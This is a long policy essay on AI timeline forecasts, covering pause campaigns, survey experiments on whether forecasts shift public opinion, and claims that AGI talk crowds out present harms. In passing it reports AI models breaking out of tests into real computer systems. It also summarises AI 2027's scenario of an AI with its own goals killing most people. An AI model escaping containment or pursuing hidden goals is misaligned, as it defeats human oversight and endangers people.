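METR's inspection of Anthropic is a better test of the two views. METR found signs of a speed-up that had looked very unlikely under forecasters' models, and it found them before AI had overtaken human researchers. This counts against Ord's claim that little will become clear in time to act.

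But if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, governments will have had less than 14 months' notice from the inspection. California's law came into force about three months after the governor signed it, so a state that moved as quickly could still respond, but the main parts of the SAFE AI Act would start too late. The inspection also took weeks and needed Anthropic's permission.

Faster progress shortens the notice a given sign provides. Suppose regulators choose a test that models pass six months before they become dangerous. If progress then doubles in speed, the same test gives three months' notice. A measure that takes 18 months to put in place once models pass the test would start 15 months after they become dangerous, instead of 12. To keep six months' notice, regulators would have to set the test at a much lower level of ability.

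This makes the pace of AI research one of the most useful things to measure. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, that would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. With regular monitoring, officials would know when their other triggers had become too late. They would still need a forecast of how much the pace would increase next year to decide how much to lower the tests' thresholds.

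### Asking for a pause now or later

People who want to pause AI development could campaign for it today or wait until AI is close to automating AI research. Shulman favours waiting. He didn't sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, though he supported a later statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He gave 80,000 Hours these reasons:

1. Extra time is worth most when AI is improving fastest. Once AI can automate AI research, having two years instead of two months to make it safe could make an enormous difference.
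2. Politicians will be readier to act when the evidence is plain.
3. A voluntary pause now would weaken the people most likely to pause again later. The most worried companies would stop while the least worried caught up. Rival countries could do the same, and could keep building chip factories and data centres in the meantime.
4. Campaigning for a pause spends political capital on something that angers opponents and gains little safety. The same effort would achieve more if it went into alignment research or government supervision of AI companies.

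He said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported.

Elmore disagrees mostly about political capital, which she expects a movement to gain by campaigning. One of her supporters cited the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who argued in 2022 that US presidents who get laws through Congress find it easier to pass more. On this view, people who visibly use their influence come to be seen as influential. But the evidence is about politicians who win, and a campaign that asks for a pause every year and never gets one might become easier to ignore.

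Another commenter on Elmore's post thought a pause was very unlikely until the public cared much more about AI, and that the pivotal moment would probably be near by then. If so, early campaigning would mainly prepare for a later pause and would be unlikely to cause a premature one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause at the pivotal moment is worth 10 and a pause now is worth 2. If campaigning now has a 5% chance of winning an early pause, that chance is worth 0.1. If the campaign also raises or lowers the odds of the later pause by five percentage points, that adds or subtracts 0.5. Whether to campaign now therefore depends mostly on how it affects the odds of the later pause, rather than on how good an early pause would be.

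Shulman's worry about losing ground also applies only to companies and countries that stop, because no one loses their lead if a campaign fails. His case against campaigning early, as opposed to pausing early, therefore rests largely on the political damage that asking could do.

The years since 2023 don't settle that question. The leading companies didn't pause after the letter, but the failed request doesn't seem to have ruined later ones. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up, and according to WLRN the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. Elmore would expect roughly this after years of campaigning. Shulman would also expect it once the evidence became stronger, and one of Amodei's reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since the summer.

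Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". It also quotes Representative Greg Casar replying that Congress must ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

Asking for too little can also do harm. Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, warned that Anthropic's draft could close the policy window, the short period in which events make new laws possible. If Congress passed a weak law and considered the issue settled, stronger rules might have to wait for the next crisis. Campaigners therefore have a reason to prepare their preferred measure before the window opens, even if they agree with Shulman about when to push for it.

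Shulman placed the pivotal moment near the point at which AI fully automates AI research, so it may now be close. The international agreement he prefers probably has the longest lead time of any measure discussed here. If negotiations take two years and the sign appears only six months before the agreement is needed, negotiations have to begin 18 months before the sign appears. Campaigners can follow Elmore and start today without knowing the date, but if they want to wait for the right moment, they need a forecast to know when to start.

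## Whether hearing that AI is near changes what people support

Many people publicise short timelines because they expect an early date to win support for stronger AI policy. Brundage concluded in 2024 that most policymakers won't act without a sense of urgency. Even Elmore, who wants far less discussion of timelines, accepts that a good estimate can be "a tool for outreach". The argument behind this has four premises:

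1. People hear the forecast.
2. They believe it, at least enough to expect powerful AI sooner than before.
3. Expecting it sooner makes them more concerned.
4. Because they are more concerned, they support stronger policies.

Fewer people remain at each step from hearing a forecast to supporting a policy. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30% of the people who hear a forecast believe it, 40% of those believers become more concerned, and 25% of that group start supporting a policy. Support would rise by only 3 percentage points.

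### The experiment that varied the date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the argument by giving people different dates. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. The control group received no timeline. The other three read that experts thought advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many jobs, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and the third by 2060.

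Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's. They also rated how worried they were about losing work and how much they supported policies such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), money for retraining, and limits on automation.

Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of those three policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast of AI taking jobs were more concerned about unemployment from technology than the control group, but their policy preferences did not differ. Menon and Zhang published these results in *The Journal of Politics*, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract.

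The argument seems to have failed mostly at the second premise. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), people who read a forecast expected automation only slightly sooner. This limits what we can learn from the experiment about the fourth premise. If someone reads that AI will take their job by 2026 and doesn't believe it, their answers don't show what they would support if they believed it.

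The experiment may also have been too small to detect small effects. If the groups were equal, each of the four had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of that size is about 5.6 points. The experiment would miss a true rise of 3 points, as in the invented example, about four times in five, but it would almost always detect a rise of 10 points. Questions answered on a scale can be somewhat more sensitive. The experiment is therefore good evidence against changing the date having a large effect on public opinion, but weak evidence that it has no effect.

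ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reported that the 2060 forecast made people more worried about losing their jobs within a decade than the 2026 forecast did. That result would weaken the case for publicising early dates. The university made the narrower claim that the 2060 forecast was the only one to raise worry significantly.

These claims are different. If worry had risen by 6 points in the 2060 group and 5 points in the 2026 group, only the first rise would have exceeded a 5.6-point margin, although the two are nearly equal. UC Merced also reports that people who read about imminent AI were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. The safer conclusion is that the early date did no better than the late one.

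Menon and Zhang suggested that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible. Their study draws on construal level theory, which holds that people picture distant events in abstract terms and nearby ones in concrete detail. An early date might therefore make job loss easier to imagine and more worrying. But the theory also holds that unlikely events feel distant. A forecast for 2026 brings job loss closer in time, but if it sounds far-fetched, it also makes job loss seem less real, and the two effects could cancel out. Menon and Zhang note that other researchers have also found that making a risk feel closer doesn't necessarily increase support for policies against it.

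### How far the public is from the forecasters

Many people would have to change their minds a great deal to accept a short timeline, such as AGI arriving in 2027, because they don't expect AGI to arrive at all. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedish adults between June and October 2024. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and most of those who did expected it to take more than 20 years.

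A larger share of the same respondents, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. The two results can be consistent, because a machine could escape control without being able to do every job. But they suggest that people can fear advanced AI without thinking about its development much as a forecaster would.

In spring 2026, the public still expected slower AI progress than experts and superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks of between three and four hours at the end of 2026. The public and the experts mostly disagreed about how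 quickly progress would continue after that.

### Experiments on automation without dates

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger, preregistered experiment that varied what people read about automation but not how soon it would come. In October and early November 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy read either an invented politician's statement about automation and AI or no statement. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, and a balanced version combined the two.

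Among people given no statement about AI, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Messages about AI can therefore change what people want, at least in general terms. A study with groups as small as Menon and Zhang's would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting even the 6.7-point effect.

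The results for particular policies fit the persuasion argument less well. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar amounts, so fear probably isn't the cause. People may favour more action on a subject after being made to think about it. A tax on robots was an exception, as people who had read the pessimistic statement supported it more than those who had read the optimistic one.

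Battiston and colleagues also offered participants a choice of real petitions. The pessimistic statement did not significantly change people's willingness to sign, and the other two reduced it by 3 to 3.5 points. About 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the differences in policy preferences had disappeared. The United States had held an election and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, so ordinary political news may have overwhelmed the effect, and a campaign would have to compete with such news too.

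*The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) found larger effects by making the message personal. In March and April 2022, the researchers asked 4,284 American workers and jobseekers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years. The average answer was about 35%. Half the participants then saw their estimate next to a figure for their occupation, coloured red if it was higher than their estimate and green if it was lower. The figures were averages of what other workers had guessed in 2020, though some participants were told the figures came from a study by Oxford economists.

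Participants who guessed at least 50 points below the figure for their occupation wanted an average income tax rate 4 points higher and a basic income roughly twice as large. They were also more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. Smaller bad surprises had smaller effects, and good news had no clear effect on support for redistribution. Attributing the figure to experts didn't make it significantly more persuasive than attributing it to workers in similar jobs.

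These effects are easy to exaggerate, because they come from people who received a very large shock. On average, though, the figure people saw was only 2.4 points above their own guess. A message to the whole country would shock some people, reassure others and roughly match what many already thought.

More worry may not lead to more political activity either. Golin and Rauh found that worse news made people somewhat more likely to say they wouldn't vote. Avery Goods, who studies political behaviour at the University of Michigan, found that people with an apocalyptic outlook are less motivated to vote and less likely to take part in politics in other ways. Goods's finding is a correlation, and some people may become gloomy because they have given up on politics. Still, campaigners have reason to check whether frightening their supporters makes them less likely to vote.

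In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had 1,041 British adults do work tasks, such as improving an email, and encouraged about half to use ChatGPT (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). The people who used it were no more afraid of losing their own jobs and became more positive about AI. They also became more supportive of social policies that protect people from hardship, perhaps because they expected other workers to suffer, and less supportive of government limits on AI. Showing people what AI can do could therefore increase support for better unemployment benefits but reduce support for an AI pause.

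### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What people learned | Set against their own estimate? | Effect on policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | When AI could replace many workers | No | None found |
| Battiston and colleagues | A politician's view of AI and the economy | No | More demand for intervention after the pessimistic or balanced statement, gone about two months later |
| Golin and Rauh | The risk to their own occupation | Yes | More support for redistribution after bad news |
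| Haslberger and colleagues | How ChatGPT performs on work tasks | No | More support for social policy, less for limits on AI |

Golin and Rauh's result can't be explained only by people responding to threats to their own jobs, though that is the obvious explanation. It fits an experiment they cite by Ladreit, in which information about the whole economy left policy preferences unchanged because people did not apply it to their own occupation. But Haslberger and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Zhang gave people general or job-specific information about automation. Both kinds changed people's beliefs about the risks without changing their policy preferences. This counts against the fourth premise more directly than the 2024 experiment does, because people did update their beliefs.

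Surprise may matter as much as personal relevance. Golin and Rauh asked for people's estimates first, then told them how far off they were. Battiston and colleagues found that their pessimistic statement increased concern about job losses mostly among people who started out optimistic. An average over everyone can hide such differences, because a forecast of 2030 would startle someone who expected 2070 but reassure someone who expected 2027.

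The questions also differed. Golin and Rauh let people name a tax rate or a sum of money, so they could detect someone moving from a small basic income to a larger one, which a question about whether people support basic income would miss. They also ran their experiment before ChatGPT existed, when a high figure for one's own job may have been more surprising. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these explanations is right. To find out, researchers could ask people when they expect AI to be able to do their job, randomly assign them to see an earlier or later date, and check whether policy views change most among those who revise their estimates most.

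The effect also depends on the policy. Haslberger and colleagues report an experiment by Gallego and others in which warnings about technology increased support for slowing it down but not for compensating workers. Menon and Zhang included limits on automation among their policies and found that giving people earlier dates for AI did not increase support for those limits.

### What experiments on jobs leave open

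Menon and Zhang's participants read one short text. In real life, people hear forecasts repeatedly, from friends and employers as well as experts, often alongside news of what AI has just done. Repetition might persuade people whom a single text does not, or it might bore them. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

The experiments are also about jobs, while many people who publicise short timelines worry mainly about catastrophe. Someone who doubts that basic income is the right response to unemployment might still want safety tests for dangerous AI. Some policies also become less attractive if AI is near. Retraining, for example, has little appeal to a worker who expects AI to take their next job within two years too. An early date could make some people keener on retraining and others less keen, leaving average support unchanged even if everyone took the forecast seriously.

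Forecasts that AI is near may have little room to increase support for AI safety rules, because most American voters already seem to favor them. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported a survey of 1,007 likely voters. Asked to choose between mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI and no regulation, 78% chose standards and 8% chose no regulation. When the alternative was a ban on more powerful AI, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording, but supporters always far outnumbered opponents.

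This poll also suggests that people don't need a short timeline to support strong rules. The public expected slower progress than experts did that spring, yet large majorities already wanted regulation. Hearing an early date might still make voters treat AI as more urgent than housing or health care, though Menon and Zhang did not set out to measure that. Such a change could matter more to a politician than a few more points of support for regulation.

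Their experiment is also old for this subject, and it might not give the same result today. In March 2024, people had to imagine AI that could replace software engineers. By the time of the June 2026 poll, Anthropic had restricted access to its model Claude Mythos because it could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. To someone who has followed the news this year, a forecast for 2027 may be more believable than a forecast for 2026 was in 2024.

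### Legislators and officials

Brundage's argument was about policymakers, who may react differently from the public. No published experiment appears to have given legislators, their staff or government officials different forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and measured which policies they supported.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the study closest to this question. In late 2021, the researchers and an AI think tank emailed about 7,300 US state legislators. Some emails told a story, for example about a man wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information, and control emails only introduced the think tank. The stories increased engagement by 30% compared with the control emails, and expert information worked about equally well.

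Engagement in the study meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. A click shows that someone in the office was curious, which is part of the first premise, but it doesn't show how the legislator would vote. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to engage. A forecast might therefore get the most attention from people who have thought least about AI, though Schiff and Schiff didn't test forecasts.

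Officials' opinions can change quickly. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and about 500 in spring 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. No message in the experiments with the public changed opinion nearly as much. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may have caused the rise, but Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes.

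Across both surveys, 57% of these officials thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Only 24% thought a basic income would be a beneficial response to AI, while 76% favoured retraining. If the public holds similar views, support for both policies was hard to change in Menon and Zhang's experiment, for basic income because it is so contested and for retraining because most people already like it.

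The first premise may often be false in Congress. *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026), by a writer on the forum LessWrong, used AI models to find and score every member's public statements. It concluded that awareness of AGI was "not widespread" and did not follow party lines. This is a rough measure, since AI did the scoring and politicians may know more about AGI than they say in public. It also predates most of the year's events.

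National security specialists are a different case, because many of them already accept short timelines. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Of the respondents, 63% expected AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) adds that the median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040.

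Respondents were also concerned. The median respondent estimated a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Respondents broadly wanted guardrails but had little confidence that institutions could provide them. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about weaknesses in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose laws and regulations.

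For this group, all four premises roughly hold, and the problems arise later, when institutions have to act. But the sample is small and far from typical of government. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. People may also have joined this field because they already thought powerful AI was near, in which case the forecast didn't cause their policy views. The survey closed before the public learned that summer that AI models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili is sure this news would have changed the answers.

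## Whether talk of future AI crowds out present problems

Critics say AI timeline forecasts can divert attention in two ways. Some say that talk of coming AGI distracts the public and politicians from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, abuse of workers and the growing power of a few companies. Others say that people in AI governance debate dates when they could be drafting laws and persuading politicians to pass them. The two complaints need different evidence, since a survey of voters can't show how think tanks should use their staff.

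### Who gains from talk of AGI

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender, both prominent critics of the AI industry, argue that AGI is a vague term that helps technology companies collect billions in private and public money while avoiding accountability. They say companies define AGI in whatever way suits them. In a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to whether a system could make $100 billion in profit.

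Hanna and Bender think promises of AGI have also shaped policy. Their examples are Stargate, an AI infrastructure project that company leaders announced with President Trump in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed that year but the Senate removed.

The AI Now Institute, a research group, makes a similar case. *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of its report *Artificial Power*, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). The chapter argues that companies can excuse their data centres' emissions today by saying AGI will solve climate change, and that governments can excuse not regulating the AI people already use by saying AGI is inevitable. The claim that AGI will transform every job also makes AI engineers seem like experts on hospitals and schools, while nurses and parents struggle to be heard.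 Brennan and colleagues think warnings of extinction have much the same effect, because they make AI sound powerful and encourage a race with China.

Hanna and Bender treated it as a mistake to expect AI to do science on its own. AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics, which weakens that part of their case. But companies can exaggerate a technology that works, so Hanna and Bender's question about who gains is still fair.

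Whether companies profit from AGI talk is a separate question from whether it crowds out present problems. Companies can profit from it without anyone forgetting about bias, and even sincere forecasts can draw attention away from present harms. Some powerful people share the critics' complaint that AGI talk is a distraction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current issues deserve our full attention (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*), and a White House adviser has called imminent AGI a distraction.

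The forum post *AGI Hype* explains why companies might prefer politicians to think about AGI. Rules written for AGI would restrict nothing if it never comes, so companies could sell ordinary AI tools with few restraints. Nobody knows how those rules would affect the industry if AGI does come. This argument assumes that rules written with AGI in mind would not restrict today's AI. That might be true of a ban on superintelligence, but the audits and safety disclosures in the joint essay would bind companies whether or not AGI arrives.

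One commenter replied that current harms and those of AGI often have similar causes, so the best policy against AGI might well start with current harms. The commenter also thought it would be a serious mistake to set policy as if AGI won't arrive merely because AGI hype benefits Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. The post's author agreed that policymakers shouldn't dismiss AGI, but wanted them to consult researchers across the field before deciding how likely it is.

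### What crowding out requires

For AGI talk to weaken protection against present harms, three things have to be true:

1. The public and politicians have a fixed amount of attention to give.
2. AGI takes its share from AI's present harms, and not from some other subject.
3. Policy follows attention, so a harm that loses attention gets weaker rules.

Even if total attention is fixed, AGI may take its share from subjects other than AI's present harms. Suppose a committee always holds 20 hearings a year, four of them on AI, all about present harms. If AGI becomes popular and the committee keeps AI at four hearings but gives three to AGI, present harms get one. If it instead raises AI to nine hearings and gives AGI four, present harms get five, one more than before. Their share of the AI hearings falls from 100% to 56%, but the five extra AI hearings replace hearings on other subjects, such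 as farming or transport.

The title of another post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, states the opposing view. Someone who starts to worry about one danger from AI may become more inclined to worry about others.

The third premise is doubtful too. Most American voters in the June 2026 poll wanted mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, but Congress still hasn't passed any. Public attention may be necessary for a new law, but it isn't enough.

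### Testing distraction on the public

The best evidence on the second premise comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

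The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading differed more in content than in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

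If the distraction theory were right, people who had read about existential risk would have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how their ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
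| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they had tested.

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without making them consistently less worried about immediate harm. In Study 1, the headlines slightly increased both worries, as one would expect if worrying about one kind of harm makes people worry more about the other, but Study 3 gave only weak evidence of an increase in worry about immediate harm. People in every group of Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

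Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the critics, and it only just missed significance. Study 3, which was larger and used the same question, found a small rise. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 on the ten-point scale is unlikely. This is good evidence that reading a few headlines doesn't make people forget about bias or job losses.

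Hoes and Gilardi's findings are weaker evidence about priorities, because participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. In some of their studies, they also asked participants to rank the harms, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings.

The experiments also tested only part of what the critics claim. Hanna and Bender object to promises of abundance as much as to threats of extinction, and they are mainly concerned with executives and politicians. Hoes and Gilardi did not compare early dates with late ones, so a forecast of AGI in 2027 might distract people more than a general warning does.

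### The agendas of governments, newspapers and funders

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats these experiments as evidence against the claim that talk of future AI distracts individuals from present problems, but it leaves the effect on institutions as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can hide documented harms.

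Swoboda and colleagues examined whether talk about existential risk distracts institutions from present harms. They broke the critics' argument into four supposed effects of such talk: hype and investment increase, executives dominate policy debates, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians write laws for future AI. For each, they asked whether it was happening, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

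One paper found little support for the argument that talk of future AI crowds out present problems. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and that executives dominated policy debates in tobacco and energy, where AGI was not an issue. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. But these examples don't show how much stronger the measures on present harms would have been if they hadn't competed with future risks for attention. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

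*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader count, covering 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. An AI model recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and in how much detail. Security, reliability and failures of governance got the most attention. Environmental harm and the devaluation of human effort got little, as the critics would expect. But the dangers of many AI systems interacting also got little, and these become more serious as AI advances, so the neglected risks are not only present ones.

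Hung and colleagues measured attention but not its causes. Their collection also mostly omits general laws, so a harm that existing discrimination law covers could look more neglected than it is.

Other counts suggest that existential risk takes up too little space to displace much:

- In news coverage from around the world, it made up about 3.5% of the negative impacts of AI that *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) recorded.
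- In Sweden, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 newspaper opinion pieces on AI and found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, just as warnings of extinction were spreading. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces and company representatives 15.
- The head of a French think tank reported that only around ten of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI discussed extinction or anything comparable, and about 7% raised loss of control.

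The French campaigner wants more attention for these risks and believes many organisations privately worry about them but avoid saying so. A subject's share of the words can also understate its importance if ministers care about it most.

Britain provides evidence for both sides. Three of the four roundtables on risk at its 2023 AI safety summit covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. A House of Lords committee, however, said that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

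Some evidence from Brussels supports AI Now's complaint about whose expertise counts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. But companies with large lobbying budgets would probably get most of the meetings even if nobody mentioned AGI.

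A 2023 analysis that Swoboda and colleagues cite looked at grants before and after that spring's warnings that AI could cause human extinction. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The author, who leans towards the side that worries about extinction, conceded that foundations may need more than a few months to change their priorities.

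Funding for AI safety has grown quickly, and Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Work on present harms may well receive a smaller share of funding than before, though not necessarily less money. Coefficient Giving also funds global health programmes, and money it didn't spend on AI safety would more likely go to those than to campaigns against biased software. Researchers would have to follow the same committees and foundations for years, and see what they dropped when they took up AGI, to find out whether crowding out happens.

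### Forecasters and lobbyists

Elmore complains that timelines distract people from solutions, such as calling their representatives. In 2025, the head of a Washington advocacy group made a related complaint, estimating that US AI governance had more than three researchers for every advocate.

He used relevant organisations' websites, and some LinkedIn pages, to sort people by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers and communications and government relations staff as advocates, and divided managers between the two groups according to what their teams did. He left out government employees, most professors and everyone working on technical safety. This gave 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He admitted he had probably misclassified some people but was confident the true ratio was between 3 to 1 and 4 to 1. He also had a stake in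 the answer, since most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund his group.

The estimate is weak evidence about timelines in particular, because it covers all governance research and leaves out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI progress. Counting them as researchers would raise the ratio of researchers to advocates to 4.0. Also counting his own ten staff, whom he left out, as advocates would lower it to 3.4.

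He argues for hiring more advocates because he thinks research changes laws only with their help. He compares researchers to surveyors, who are useful to a crew of 1,000 builders, though a crew of two can't spare anyone to survey full time. He places predictions at least four steps from a change in AI companies' incentives, because people have to use the prediction to assess a policy, draft that policy and promote it, and then legislators have to pass it. His own meetings suggested that Congress lacked simpler information, which forecasts would not have provided. In December 2024, at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers.

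Moving even 20 of the researchers into advocacy would raise the number of advocates by 36% and lower the ratio of researchers to advocates to 2.4. But forecasters may not make good lobbyists. The same advocate says the best lobbyists are extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers, and that such people are uncommon among researchers. Replying to Elmore, Tlevin agreed that perhaps more effort should go elsewhere if money and staff can easily move, but thought timeline models had been useful for strategy and for informing outsiders.

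Another commenter told Elmore that forecasting also teaches people what kinds of AI to prepare for. The commenter thought that teaching AI human values now looks much easier than early safety researchers expected, but that nobody knows how to verify that a system far more intelligent than us is acting in our interests. That would be a reason to spend more on verification, no matter when such a system arrives.

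Elmore answered that our knowledge is not detailed enough for this sort of planning, and that only slowing AI down and putting it under democratic control has a real chance of helping. She underrates what scenarios can contribute to policy. In the joint essay, people with opposite expectations agreed that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI. Someone drafting a law is unlikely to ask for that without first thinking about how AI could speed up its own development.

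A third commenter wanted forecasters to focus on the few assumptions that many timeline models depend on, such as whether computing power will keep getting cheaper and whether AI can rapidly improve itself through software alone, because refining the other estimates barely changes the predicted date. These assumptions also matter in policy disputes, such as whether to slow AI down or try to stay ahead of China.

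## What missed dates do to credibility

Brundage's last argument against timeline research, which he called his weakest, was that it could damage the field's reputation. Other people consider this the best reason to be careful with dates. Suppose a forecaster names a year and the predicted event doesn't happen by then. The public decides the forecaster was wrong, even if the forecast gave only a probability, and starts to distrust everyone who warns about AI. A later, more accurate warning then gets less attention than it deserves.

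Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, argued in 2023 that if dangerous AI didn't arrive as soon as people expected, political leaders would be harder to convince a second time. Leading AI scientists and chief executives had just begun to talk publicly about extinction, and people outside the field were hearing that dangerous AI was close. He thought it was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30. If he was right, by 2028 AI would have brought many benefits and some ordinary harms, and the alarm of 2023 would look "a bit silly" when the real danger was only starting to grow.

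He advised campaigners to say openly that the wait could well be longer than a decade, and to give reasons for acting now that don't depend on the date. He also wanted them to work with researchers studying present harms, who would probably look right in hindsight.

One commenter replied that few people would think the warnings foolish, because AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033 even if transformative AI was decades off. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. Another commenter thought impressive products would make matters worse, because people would enjoy them, see little harm, and accuse people worried about AI of slowing down something wonderful.

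So far the backlash he feared has not come, and most American voters want safety standards for advanced AI. But he was describing a world in which AI develops slowly, and it has developed quickly since 2023, so his argument hasn't had a fair test.

Writing in Forethought in 2026, Ord predicted that if 2027 passes uneventfully, some people will dismiss those who warn about AI, because so many have heard of *AI 2027* and so many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. He thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, though academics may hope they treat it as a median.

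### The dates in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story about the next few years and called it their best guess. The story starts in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants. In early 2027 the leading AI company comes close to automating programming, and China steals its model. AI then takes over AI research and improves itself, and within about a year it far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task.

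The story has two endings. In one, the company sees signs that its AI has developed goals of its own and slows down for a few months. In the other, it keeps racing against China, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings partly because a single ending might have made them seem too confident in it.

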